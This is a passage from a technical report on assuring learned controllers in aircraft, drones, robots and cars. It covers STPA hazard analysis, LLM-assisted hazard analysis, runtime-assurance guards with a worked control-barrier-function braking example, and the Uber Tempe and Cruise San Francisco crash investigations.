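| It sends no command | The component has a fault | Send a default value and notify the pilot |
| It sends a command too early or too late | The network is out of step with the guard and airframe | Synchronise the clocks |
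| It sends no data to the recorder | The design is flawed or time runs out | Check the recording and alert the crew |

Only the first row concerns what the network has learned, and its explanation is a single line. A network might also give a dangerous command because the simulator was inaccurate, the situation was missing from its training, or the penalties were too weak. The analysis does not separate these causes, and the requirement includes no way to tell when training has dealt with them.

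The guard's output received far more attention than the network's, with 16 requirements against five. The guard's requirements cover faulty position reports, slow calculations, lost signals and a speed sent in feet per second to a component that expects knots. Engineers can list such causes because they design the guard themselves. Concentrating on the guard makes sense if the guard is what keeps the aircraft safe, but the safety case then depends heavily on it.

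The analysis also found that the network, the guard and the envelope monitor all receive the same position data from the aircraft, so one wrong reading could cause errors in all three layers. Hobbs and colleagues propose that the safety pilot compare the instruments with the view from the cockpit. That is reasonable in a flight test, but the test was meant to prepare for uncrewed wingmen, which would have no pilot on board to make the comparison.

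The guard would not cover everything, either. Hobbs and colleagues listed four "soft" constraints that the network should learn to respect but that nothing would strictly enforce. One is that the wingman should stay out of the lead aircraft's jet wash, the turbulent air behind it, where lingering could cause a loss of control. The test would rely on the network's training and an alert pilot to prevent this. The analysis made this reliance explicit, and one requirement is that the pilot must know about it.

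Hobbs and colleagues said their requirements were at an early research stage and left the acceptable rates of missed and unnecessary interventions for later. Many requirements were for the crew to follow a "contingency plan" that nobody had yet written. Interviews had produced 14 general scenarios, such as a loss of GPS or a distracted pilot, before the analysis of individual commands began, so it is hard to tell how much the method itself contributed. Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023) also used the results in an argument for certification. In *Bridging the Gap*, they applied assurance arguments to the US military's airworthiness criteria for a neural network with a guard, because they considered such networks difficult or impossible to certify under those criteria.

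### What has flown since 2022

No flight report for Have Leash seems to have appeared, but several of its parts have flown separately, mostly on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 that Hobbs and colleagues had considered for the test. The X-62 can imitate other aircraft and return control to a safety pilot.

Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that learned controllers flew the X-62 in mock dogfights against crewed F-16s in 2023, coming as close as 2,000 feet. The programme made 21 test flights, and the safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights. This record is encouraging, but Kohler does not give the number of dogfights or say whether any automatic protection stepped in.

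In September 2024 the same aircraft flew with a guard but no neural network for it to supervise. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes five flights in which a human pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, airspace and acceleration. The guard uses control barrier functions, a mathematical method for keeping a system inside a safe region. It completed all 14 test points, although the measured acceleration briefly exceeded its limit by a fraction of a g. A hostile pilot is a useful substitute for an unpredictable network, but a network may issue combinations of commands that no pilot would try. The tests also left out collision avoidance, the more dangerous half of the Have Leash plan.

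The tests of the full combination that came closest to flight used simulation and small drones. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a simulation in which a network trained by reinforcement learning flew an X-62 and a guard steered the plane away from another aircraft. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) used drones to demonstrate guarded networks that might one day inspect satellites.

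AI agents have continued to fly the X-62. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) reports that a Lockheed Martin agent took direct control of the aircraft in a missile-evasion scenario. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that an agent used live infrared data to intercept an airborne target in April 2026. Kohler also describes a parallel programme that integrated another company's agent and tested safety rules meant to stop autonomous aircraft from exceeding limits set by their users, but does not say whether those rules constrained that agent in flight.

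These flights show that learned controllers can fly a fighter aircraft with a pilot ready to take over. They are much weaker evidence about the 2022 analysis, because the published accounts do not compare what happened in the air with the hazards and unsafe commands that Hobbs and colleagues listed.

### A drone in the wind

The drone trial appears in *RL-STPA*, by Senczyszyn and colleagues at Michigan Technological University and two other organisations. They simulated a small quadrotor that had to carry a package through a forest. It had to fly no faster than 15 metres per second, stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles and deliver within half a metre of the target. Like Hobbs and colleagues, they started with an ordinary list of losses and hazards. Theirs had four losses and three hazards, one of which was getting closer to an obstacle than the minimum separation.

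Senczyszyn and colleagues then departed from standard STPA by dividing the drone's mission into three phases instead of using a control structure. The phases were take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. A traditional controller has separate parts for perception, route planning and motor control, which engineers can analyse in turn. The drone's network goes straight from sensor readings to commands. They argue that engineers would therefore have to consider every combination of state and command at once, which soon becomes impossible to compute with continuous quantities such as position and speed. The network learned the whole mission, but the team tested it on individual phases.

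This argument is not a convincing reason to drop the control structure. Hobbs and colleagues planned for the same type of network and drew it as one box. Engineers can also keep the number of contexts manageable by describing each one with a few relevant facts, as in the warehouse analysis.

The change also had a drawback. The team treated "obstacle avoidance" as a command, although the motors never receive such a command. Their first unsafe control action, that the network fails to avoid an obstacle when approaching it, adds little to the hazard they had already identified. A control structure would have shown the drone's laser sensor, satellite positioning and motors, with the signals between them, and would have prompted questions about each. Dividing the mission into phases is more useful for deciding where to test.

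Their reason for replacing the causal analysis is stronger. Nobody can read the causes of an unsafe command from a trained network, so Senczyszyn and colleagues disturb the system and observe when it fails. Their method calls for trying many combinations of sensor noise, blocked views, delayed signals, sluggish motors, wind and fog. This yields correlations between conditions and failures, and they acknowledge that causal understanding of the network's decisions remains limited.

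The published demonstration varied only the wind and the arrangement of trees. The drone had to fly from one side of an obstacle to a point on the other. The table gives its success rate with a single tree, and the last column gives the upper 95 per cent confidence bound on the failure rate. That bound assumes 20 runs at every wind speed, which is consistent with the published percentages.

| Wind (metres per second) | Success rate | Upper limit on true failure rate |
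|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 14% |
| 2.25 | 100% | 14% |
| 4.5 | 95% | 22% |
| 9 | 55% | 65% |
| 18 | 40% | 78% |

The perfect scores don't rule out frequent failures, because a drone that failed in 14 per cent of flights would still complete 20 in a row about one time in 20. The results in the two strongest winds differ by only three flights, which could also be chance with so few runs. The drop between 4.5 and 9 metres per second is too large to dismiss as chance.

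Success rate was also the wrong measure, because a run could succeed and still be hazardous. In still air, every run counted as a success because the drone got past the tree, but it came closer than the permitted 0.25 metres, which the team had defined as a hazard. The team did define a score for such breaches, −5(*d*₀ − *d*)/*d*₀, where *d* is the distance to the obstacle and *d*₀ is the minimum separation, so a drone at half the permitted distance scores −2.5. A table of how often the drone breached the limit, and by how much, would have been more informative than the success rates.

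Senczyszyn and colleagues' results do not support their conclusion that the network was safe to deploy in conditions close to its original training, with wind of up to 4.5 metres per second and obstacles that do not vary in size. At that wind speed one run in 20 failed, and the separation limit did not hold even without wind. With three trees instead of one, the success rate in still air fell to 90 per cent.

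The failures are also poorly explained. The team attributed most of them to avoidance commands that were too strong or too weak, but did not explain why the network gave those commands. The network may not have caused every failure. The strongest wind blew faster than the drone was allowed to fly, so any controller might have failed some of those runs. Testing a hand-written controller on the same course would have helped to separate the network's mistakes from the drone's physical limits.

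Senczyszyn and colleagues left out the results of their most informative experiment for lack of space. After the tests, they added training in progressively stronger wind and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. This is nearly the remedy that Hobbs and colleagues had prescribed for dangerous commands, so the results would have shown whether it works.

### Language models as analysts' aids

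Both trials relied on experts to fill in the tables, and Hobbs and colleagues found that the requirements for messages between the two aircraft became repetitive. Language models are good at repetitive writing, and several groups have tried using them for part of the work.

Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, asked ChatGPT to look for unsafe control actions in an emergency braking system for cars and a system that manages electricity demand. They compared its answers with published analyses by human experts. ChatGPT was too unreliable to work alone, but experts who went back and forth with it could do better than experts without it. Prompts written specifically for STPA made the answers more relevant but less comprehensive, which is a poor trade in hazard analysis because an omission can matter more than an irrelevant entry. Current models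 are far more capable than those tested, so the finding that ChatGPT is too unreliable to work alone may no longer hold.

Later tools cover more of the process. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, released free software that drafts parts of an analysis and tracks the links between them. They report high accuracy on STPA models that engineers and researchers had built for real systems. Hong and colleagues, whose language model produced more than a thousand hazards for a hiking application, worry that such help will encourage developers without safety training to do superficial analyses and rely too much on the model.

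*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) deals with some of these problems by giving the language model less freedom. Ordinary code creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, command and way the command could be unsafe. The model must either fill in each entry or explain why it does not apply. With models from five vendors, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. It could still overlook dangerous contexts within an entry.

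Tetteh and colleagues also ran STPA on their own tool, treating the language model as a controller that could issue unsafe output. They describe dangers such as citing safety standards that do not exist, writing constraints too vague to test and leaving no record of which prompt produced which result. They turned the findings into rules for the tool. On 20 adversarial test cases, the rules about how it should write an analysis raised its average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85, whereas a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made no difference. The score measures how carefully the tool behaves, not whether it finds the most important hazards.

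One safeguard is to have two models analyse the same system and then compare their lists, but the comparison proved difficult. An early version of the tool reported total disagreement whenever two models used different names for the same controller. Matching by shared words helped, but its match rate was still 43 to 61 percentage points lower than that of a method that compares meanings. Even if the lists agreed, that would be only limited evidence that they were complete, because models trained on similar text may overlook the same hazard.

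### Which steps became sampling

Language models can speed up the listing of hazards and commands, which was already the easier part of STPA to apply to a learned controller. Qi, Zhao and colleagues left out the search for causes altogether. The aircraft and drone trials show how differently the steps fared:

| STPA step | Have Leash | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Losses and hazards | Unchanged | Unchanged |
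| Control structure | Unchanged, with the network as one box | Replaced by mission phases |
| Unsafe control actions | Unchanged | Same four categories, applied to behaviour instead of commands |
| Causes of the network's unsafe commands | One line about training | Replaced by test runs |
| Causes elsewhere in the system | Listed in detail | Partly covered by the proposed disturbances |

Losses and hazards could still be identified in the usual way in both trials. The control structure and the unsafe control actions could be too in Have Leash, and the drone team gave no good reason why this would not have worked in its own trial. Only the search for causes of the network's own unsafe commands had to be replaced by sampling. Two trials are a small basis for a general rule, especially as one analysed a network that did not yet exist and the other took place entirely in simulation. *Systematic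 Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies the method to general-purpose models, where even listing the commands is harder.

Identifying a loss scenario with a known mechanism, like that of the Mars Polar Lander, shows engineers what to fix. Sampling replaces this step with test runs, which measure only how often one version of the network fails under the conditions tested. Retraining the network makes that failure rate out of date.

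Sampling also brings back much of the variety that STPA had removed. The 16 contexts for the warehouse robot left out clothing, but a test of its network has to include it, because clothing may affect whether the network detects a worker. With five kinds of clothing and four kinds of lighting, the 16 contexts become 320 test conditions. Twenty runs in each condition would total 6,400, and even if the network passed every run, a failure rate of up to 14 per cent would still be plausible in any one condition. Hobbs and colleagues could explain the network's dangerous commands in a single line only because they expected a guard to stop those commands.

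## Guards that limit what the AI component can do

The guard in the Have Leash plan is an example of runtime assurance. Engineers have to show in advance that a simpler program will catch an unsafe command from the network in time, a claim mostly about airframes, brakes and sensors. They do not have to show that the network always gives safe commands. Power stations and chemical plants have long had separate protection systems for much the same reason.

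### Switching, filtering and blending

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains that it was originally meant to let engineers try out new, complicated controllers on safety-critical systems and update control software while it was running. A high-performance controller, which nobody has to trust, normally runs the system. A backup controller does something simple and well understood, such as braking in a straight line. A monitor switches control between them.

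The monitor predicts where the network's command would take the system and checks whether the backup controller could still recover from there, without needing to assess whether the command is a good one. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) bases its monitor on the backup controller's region of attraction, the set of states from which the controller is certain to bring the system back. If engineers overestimate this region, the monitor switches too late, and if they underestimate it, the backup controller keeps taking over when nothing is wrong.

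A switching guard like this replaces the network's command outright. Hobbs and colleagues planned a filtering guard, which picks, out of all the safe commands *u*, the one with the smallest value of ‖*u* − *u*₀‖², where *u*₀ is what the network asked for. They also describe latched guards, which keep control until the system meets some set condition. The guard that Singletary and colleagues flew on the X-62 blends two commands:

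*u* = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, with λ = e^(−β*h*)

Here *h* is the remaining safety margin and β sets how sharply the guard takes over. Far from any limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot flies the aircraft. At the limit, λ is 1 and the backup manoeuvre has full control.

Jäger and colleagues compare the drawbacks of each design. A filter has to solve an optimisation problem in every control period, and the problem may have no solution when constraints conflict. Near the edge of the safe region, the filter can also turn on and off rapidly, which wears out the motors. Blending is smoother, but two sensible commands can cancel each other out. If the network steers left around a post and the backup controller steers right, the averaged command sends the robot straight at the post. Singletary and colleagues deal with this by giving the backup manoeuvre full control at the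 boundary, and prove that this keeps the modelled system safe. Jäger and colleagues favour switching, the approach they were developing, because it needs little computing power. Their monitor took an average of 0.03 milliseconds to reach a decision and at most 4.1, well within the robot's 50-millisecond control period.

### The aviation standard

ASTM publishes a standard for guards in aircraft, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, usually known by its number, F3269. ASTM first issued it in 2017, approved the present edition in July 2021, and still lists that edition in its 2026 volume. The committee wrote it with uncrewed aircraft in mind, when no regulator had accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial uncrewed aircraft that contained the kind of software these guards limit.

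The standard calls the untrusted part the complex function. This can be a neural network, a commercial product whose source code is unavailable, or a person. The designer surrounds it with four components built to the level of rigour the safety assessment requires. An input manager checks incoming data, a safety monitor watches for unsafe conditions, a recovery function supplies a safe alternative command, and a switch passes on either that command or the complex function's. The recovery function may use only data that the input manager has checked.

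ASTM has designers draw two boundaries. The aircraft must never cross the outer one, and if it does, the guard has failed. The recovery function takes over when the aircraft reaches the inner one. The gap between them must be wide enough for everything that happens after a dangerous reading, including the sensor delay, the decision, the switch and the recovery manoeuvre.

Designers also have to work out which conditions the guard covers. It covers only those in which the monitor can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function can deal with it. For example, a monitor may detect a collision course at any speed, but the pull-up manoeuvre works only when the aircraft is flying fast enough to climb. Below that speed the guard does not protect the aircraft, so designers need another way to keep it from flying that slowly.

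The ASTM standard lets designers upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval, which is its most attractive feature for a company that retrains its network every few months. Unlike a measured failure rate, an argument about a guard still holds after the network changes, provided that it did not depend on the old network. ASTM warns designers not to use a guard as a substitute for designing the complex function well.

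### The safe set and the barrier condition

To prove that a guard works, engineers describe the system's state with a few numbers, such as position and speed. They then choose a function *h* of the state that measures the safety margin. The *safe set* contains all states in which *h* is zero or more.

A safe set is useful only if the system can stay in it. The set is *forward invariant* under a given controller if a system that starts inside it always stays inside. It is *control invariant* if at least one controller can achieve this with the commands available. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a wingman that must keep a minimum distance from the lead aircraft. The set of states that satisfy this rule is not control invariant, because if the wingman is at exactly the minimum distance and closing fast, no command can prevent a breach a moment later. The margin must therefore account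 for speed as well as distance.

Once engineers have a control invariant set, they can keep the system inside it with a condition on how fast the margin shrinks. Writing *ḣ* for the rate of change of *h*, the *barrier condition* is

*ḣ* ≥ −γ*h*

where γ is a positive constant that the designer chooses. With a large margin, the system may use it up quickly. As the margin gets smaller, the permitted rate falls, and at *h* = 0 the margin may not shrink at all. If the condition always holds, the margin at time *t* is at least its starting value multiplied by e^(−γ*t*), which gets ever closer to zero but never becomes negative.

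### A worked example

Suppose a vehicle is approaching a stationary obstacle at distance *d* and speed *v*, and its brakes can slow it by *b* metres per second every second. It needs a distance of *v*²/(2*b*) to stop, so its margin is

*h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*b*)

The distance shrinks at rate *v*, and the speed changes at rate *u*, the acceleration that the network commands. The margin therefore changes at the rate *ḣ* = −*v* − *vu*/*b*. Putting this into the barrier condition and solving for *u* gives

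*u* ≤ *b*(γ*h*/*v* − 1)

The guard compares the network's command with this limit and passes on the lower of the two. With *d* = 40 m, *v* = 12 m/s, *b* = 4 m/s² and γ = 1 per second, the stopping distance is 18 metres and the margin is 22 metres. The network may then accelerate by up to 3.3 m/s². At the same speed but closer to the obstacle, the limit tightens:

| Distance (m) | Margin *h* (m) | Highest permitted acceleration (m/s²) |
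|---|---|---|
| 40 | 22 | 3.3 |
| 30 | 12 | 0 |
| 24 | 6 | −2 (half braking) |
| 18 | 0 | −4 (full braking) |

γ determines how early the guard acts. If γ were 0.5, the vehicle would already have to brake slightly at 40 metres. If it were 2, the acceleration limit at 40 metres would be 10.7 m/s², which is more than most vehicles can reach, so the guard would have no effect there. Full braking begins at 18 metres in either case.

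The limit depends only on distance, speed and brakes, not on how the AI component might fail. A safety case can still use this method, as it can use a mechanical speed limiter, if the other premises are true.

### What the proof assumes

The proof holds only if the state estimate is accurate. Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 12 m/s and its sensor reports an obstacle 18 metres away when the actual distance is 14 metres. The guard correctly orders full braking, but the vehicle still hits the obstacle at 5.7 m/s, or about 20 kilometres per hour.

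It also needs a correct model of the physics. On a wet surface where the brakes slow the vehicle at 3 m/s² instead of 4, it still starts braking at 18 metres and is moving at 6 m/s when it reaches the obstacle. The formula also leaves out the delay before the brakes act, and a quarter-second delay at this speed uses up 3 metres. If the obstacle is a person walking towards the vehicle at 1.5 m/s, they cover 4.5 metres in the three seconds the vehicle takes to stop. Engineers can add terms to *h* for each of these effects, but only if they anticipate them.

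Jäger and colleagues measured how much an incomplete model can matter. Their delivery robot had to stay within 1 metre of its planned path, as it would on a pavement. In the basic simulation, which used the same equations as the proof, they made the robot steer the wrong way for three seconds while the guard looked one control period (0.05 seconds) ahead. The robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres from its path in 4,000 runs. But the guard with the same look-ahead failed badly when the team injected faults into the physical robot as it drove round circular tracks. The table totals the results across three arrangements of backup controller and three sizes of circle.

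| Look-ahead (seconds) | Interventions | Breaches of the 1-metre limit | Largest deviation (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 48 | 27 | 11.4 |
| 0.25 | 58 | 36 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 129 | 3 | 1.1 |
| 0.75 | 70 | 0 | 0.7 |

The proof was valid for a robot that responds instantly and whose wheels never slip. For the real robot, the team found a safe look-ahead by trying several. This is a reasonable way to set a margin, but the claim that the robot stays within 1 metre now rests partly on observation rather than proof. The team saw no breaches in 70 interventions, which would still be consistent with a true breach rate of about 4 per cent. Jäger and colleagues suggest adding wheel slip, delays and acceleration limits to the model so that calculation can replace the tuning.

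The X-62 briefly exceeded its acceleration limit because of a smaller mismatch. Singletary and colleagues capped the commanded acceleration and assumed the aircraft would approach the commanded value smoothly, but the real controls overshot it. They could have removed the overshoot with a slightly lower cap or a more detailed model.

The guard must have enough control authority, meaning that the brakes, motors or control surfaces can deliver what it commands. This is easy to check in the braking example. The limit on *u* never falls below −*b* while *h* is zero or more, so the guard never commands more braking than the vehicle has. There is no such simple formula for aircraft, so Singletary and colleagues had the guard repeatedly simulate a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, from the aircraft's current state. A state belongs to the safe set if the simulated turn would respect every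 limit throughout and finish in a condition that engineers already know to be safe. The margin is the smallest one that the aircraft would have at any point in the turn.

That calculation also depends on having a safe state to reach. A car can usually stop, but an aeroplane has to keep flying, so its backup manoeuvre ends in level flight away from the boundary. Even stopping is safe only in some places, as the robot in front of the fire exit shows. Bloomfield and Rushby cite dozens of incidents, reported by San Francisco, in which robotaxis interfered with emergency responders. A guard that measures only the distance to the nearest obstacle would not have detected this interference.

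Finally, the guard has to be independent of the AI component. The derivation no longer describes the vehicle if the network can change the value of *b* stored in the guard, delay the guard's calculations by overloading a shared processor, or send commands to the motors without going through the guard. Even the Have Leash guard, which Hobbs and colleagues meant to be completely independent, shared its position data with the network. In the braking example, a network that also supplied the distance *d* would control the guard's main input.

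### Guards that use AI and guards that do not

Bloomfield and Rushby base their classification of guarded systems on this last point. They separate a system's *local model*, its current picture of its surroundings, from its *domain model*, which describes how things in that picture move and interact. Engineers can write down and check the formula for stopping distance, which is part of the domain model, but the system needs a sensor to get the distance to the nearest person, which is part of the local model.

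A system is *assuredly guarded* if its guards use no AI to perceive the world or choose an action, and engineers have assured them in the conventional way. Bloomfield and Rushby's example is an uncrewed aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a given block of airspace. Ordinary navigation equipment can locate the aircraft, and an ordinary guidance system can turn it back. They add that many robots could work inside a similar virtual cage. If the guard is so simple and so well checked that it may contain no faults, engineers can make very strong claims about the whole system while knowing almost nothing about the AI component.

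A system is *unassuredly guarded* if its guards depend on AI, usually to perceive the world. A self-driving car's guard may use a correct physical model, but it also needs the positions of pedestrians, and a learned perception system may be the only source of that information. The guard's safety proof then holds only when the perception is right.

Designers sometimes have a choice between the two. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving an autonomous shuttle bus its own isolated track so that it does not have to recognise other traffic. The warehouse company could similarly fence off the aisles where its robots drive fast, and rely on a guard that uses only the robot's position. This would make the safety case much stronger, though the company would lose some of the flexibility that made the network attractive.

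Another compromise is a crude guard with conventional sensors, like the automatic emergency braking in ordinary cars. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that such a guard is enough for a self-driving car. One classification of accidents involving human drivers has 37 categories. Only some of them involve running into something ahead, and braking is a poor response to others. They also give the opposite view, that the variety of causes hardly matters in the last second before a crash, when only braking or swerving can help. Even if that is right, engineers would have to show that the guard always chooses correctly between the two.

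### How often guards intervene

Few tests have combined a learned controller with a guard and counted the interventions. Jäger and colleagues did this on their delivery robot, with a neural network trained to imitate a human driver. In three runs along an urban test track, the guard intervened three times in total, for at most 1.05 seconds each time, and the robot strayed at most 0.41 metres from its path. These figures exclude interventions at the start and end of each run, which the team attributed to breaks in the planned path. The guard looked 0.6 seconds ahead, which was between a setting that had allowed breaches and one that had not. Because the robot never got halfway to its limit, the runs are better evidence of how rarely the guard intervenes than of how well it would cope with a bad network.

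In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a study of learned controllers for agile drone flight, the guard intervened far more often. It backed the drone off, nudged it, or made it stall or hold an average of five to seven times per mission, depending on the version of the controller. On one type of mission, one version succeeded in 7 of 36 attempts without the guard and 20 of 36 with it, and a repeat gave almost the same result (6 and 19). A guard can therefore improve performance as well as safety, since a drone that avoids a collision may go on to finish its mission. However, across all the mission types, the same version still failed in 86 of 180 attempts with the guard. ASTM's warning about poor design applies here, because the guard was making up for a controller that failed four times out of five on its own.

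Interventions also don't correct commands that are safe to carry out but wrong. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that a guard on the vehicle alone did not keep a mission correct when the high-level commands were faulty. Similarly, a warehouse robot with a perfect guard could carry a pallet of solvent to the bay beside the heaters without coming near anyone. If leaving solvent there is dangerous, the hazard analysis has to include it, and another component has to prevent it.

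### The cost of false alarms

The guard with the longest service record, the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) on US Air Force F-16s, limits a human pilot rather than an AI component. ASTM uses it as a worked example, with the pilot as the complex function. The pilot is licensed but may still be disoriented or unconscious. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes how the system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The company credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since late 2014, while *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Neither figure comes with the number of times the system pulled up unnecessarily, so neither is a rate.

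Its designers gave preventing needless activations a higher priority than recovering the aircraft, according to *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*. Fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose, and a system that took control during a low pass could ruin the mission or cause an accident itself. Pilots who stopped trusting it would presumably switch it off. The FAA evaluated a similar system for light aircraft in *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (2025), and measured both how well it protected the aircraft and how often it was a nuisance.

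*Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) turns this priority into a rule. An activation is not a nuisance if the recovery uses the strongest manoeuvre allowed and the aircraft's lowest point just touches the edge of the forbidden zone. The guard should therefore wait until the last possible moment, which in the braking example would mean doing nothing until 18 metres and then braking as hard as possible. A very large γ produces this behaviour, but it leaves no margin for a wet surface or a sensor that reads 4 metres too long. A designer who wants fewer false alarms therefore needs better evidence for the premises of the proof.

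Singletary and colleagues made the opposite choice in the X-62 flights. They found that their guard became active relatively far from the altitude floor, and that the aircraft bobbed up and down near its limits as control passed back and forth between pilot and guard. They could have reduced the bobbing by giving the guard more authority near the limit, but they wanted the pilot to keep some control.

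Poor information can force a similar trade-off. Jäger and colleagues' guard had to estimate how sharply the path ahead bent. Sensor noise triggered false alarms when the guard used only a few nearby points, but with many points it could miss a sharp bend and intervene too late. They used many points on the physical robot, and the guard still intervened once, for a single control period, because the navigation software had redrawn the path. On the widest of their circular tracks, with a look-ahead of half a second, the guard intervened between 25 and 28 times for each arrangement of backup controllers, although the team had injected at most ten faults. Some of these were probably repeat interventions during a single fault, but the counts do not separate them from false alarms.

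Even a small error rate can cause frequent false alarms in a guard that makes many decisions. If the warehouse robot's guard checks commands 20 times a second, it makes 576,000 decisions in an eight-hour shift. With one false alarm in every 100,000 decisions, the robot would stop unnecessarily about six times per shift, and a fleet of 50 would have nearly 300 such stops. Each sudden stop could tip a tall load or leave a robot blocking an escape route, both of which the company lists as hazards.

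The network can learn to avoid triggering the guard, and Bloomfield and Rushby argue that it must. A self-driving car may correctly calculate that a manoeuvre is safe and still have to choose a worse one, because the safe manoeuvre would set off the emergency brakes. They conclude that engineers must design the layers of such a system together. This weakens the separation between guard and network that made the guard appealing. The guard's proof still doesn't depend on facts about the network, but a network trained around one guard may perform badly with another. A company that changes the guard's settings may therefore have to retrain the network.

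## When the guard depends on learned perception

On a city street, a guard that limits a vehicle's speed by its stopping distance usually depends on learned perception to locate the people ahead. A vehicle travelling at 12 m/s with a maximum deceleration of 4 m/s² needs 18 metres to stop. If an obstacle is exactly 18 metres away, the margin is zero and the vehicle must brake fully. But if perception overestimates this distance as 26 metres, the guard calculates a margin of 8 metres and permits braking as gentle as 1.3 m/s².

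An overstated distance is the simplest kind of perception error. Perception software may also detect an obstacle and wrongly predict that it will stay out of the way, or lose track of it altogether. Both have happened in crashes that investigators reconstructed to within a fraction of a second.

### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car that Uber had built by adding its own sensors and software to a Volvo struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB, which investigated the crash, the software predicted an object's path from its type and its earlier positions. The software discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object, and it assumed that unknown objects were stationary.

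| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
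| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's way |

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian, and Uber's design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, but the sensors had detected her in good time. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 50 metres from the point of impact 2.6 seconds before the collision, travelling at 20 m/s. Even with Uber's limits on automatic braking, which capped it at 7 m/s² and restricted how quickly it could build up, the car could have stopped in about 42 metres, plus the distance it covered before the brakes responded. A guard with a perfect formula for stopping distance would still have missed this chance to stop if it had used the same local model, in which the woman was either standing still or moving along the next lane.

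The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the human operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began. By the time it ended, only harder braking than Uber allowed could have prevented the crash. In that situation, the system was designed to slow the car gently and sound a warning. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on a phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.

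The Volvo came with its own guard, an automatic emergency braking system. It switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brake unit could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system active, using 20 variations of the woman's path. The simulated car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

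Volvo was assessing its own product and assumed ideal sensors. The real car was also travelling at about 43 miles per hour, the highest speed at which the system could handle pedestrians, so the system might have done worse on the road. Still, the simulation suggests that a fairly simple guard with its own perception can be more useful than a sophisticated one that inherits the main system's mistakes.

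### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. In a regulatory filing, Cruise (2024) released the report of an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

The woman landed about 6.5 metres ahead of the taxi, 0.78 seconds before it reached her. The perception software had tracked her only intermittently since the first collision, but it did detect something in the road, and it commanded braking a quarter of a second before impact. The taxi hit her at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her and stopped. A twentieth of a second later, it moved off and dragged her for about 6 metres.

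It did so to reach a supposedly safe state. Cruise had designed the taxi to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but to pull over to the edge of the road after a less serious side collision. At the moment of impact, the lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, had only the woman's raised leg in view. The software placed her beside the taxi instead of in front of it, and the taxi began to pull over. It was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected it as a place to stop. The taxi finally stopped because its wheels were turning at different rates. The software had not recognised that a person was underneath, although a side camera had her legs in view throughout.

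After a collision, the software treated anything other than a vehicle as a pedestrian, so classification did not affect the decision to pull over. A similarly cautious rule about unknown objects might have helped in Tempe, but the rule did not help in San Francisco because the software had the woman's position wrong.

Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, objects to the term "minimal risk condition", the industry's name for the state the taxi was trying to reach. The term means only a stable stop, which may not be the least risky option. The same problem can affect a guard's backup manoeuvre. When the X-62's guard turned the aircraft away from a boundary, engineers already knew that level flight on the other side was safe. Cruise's software had to rely on perception to determine whether moving was safe at all. Koopman argues that the taxi should at least have waited for a remote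 operator's approval. Remote staff connected within about five seconds, but the taxi was already pulling over by then.

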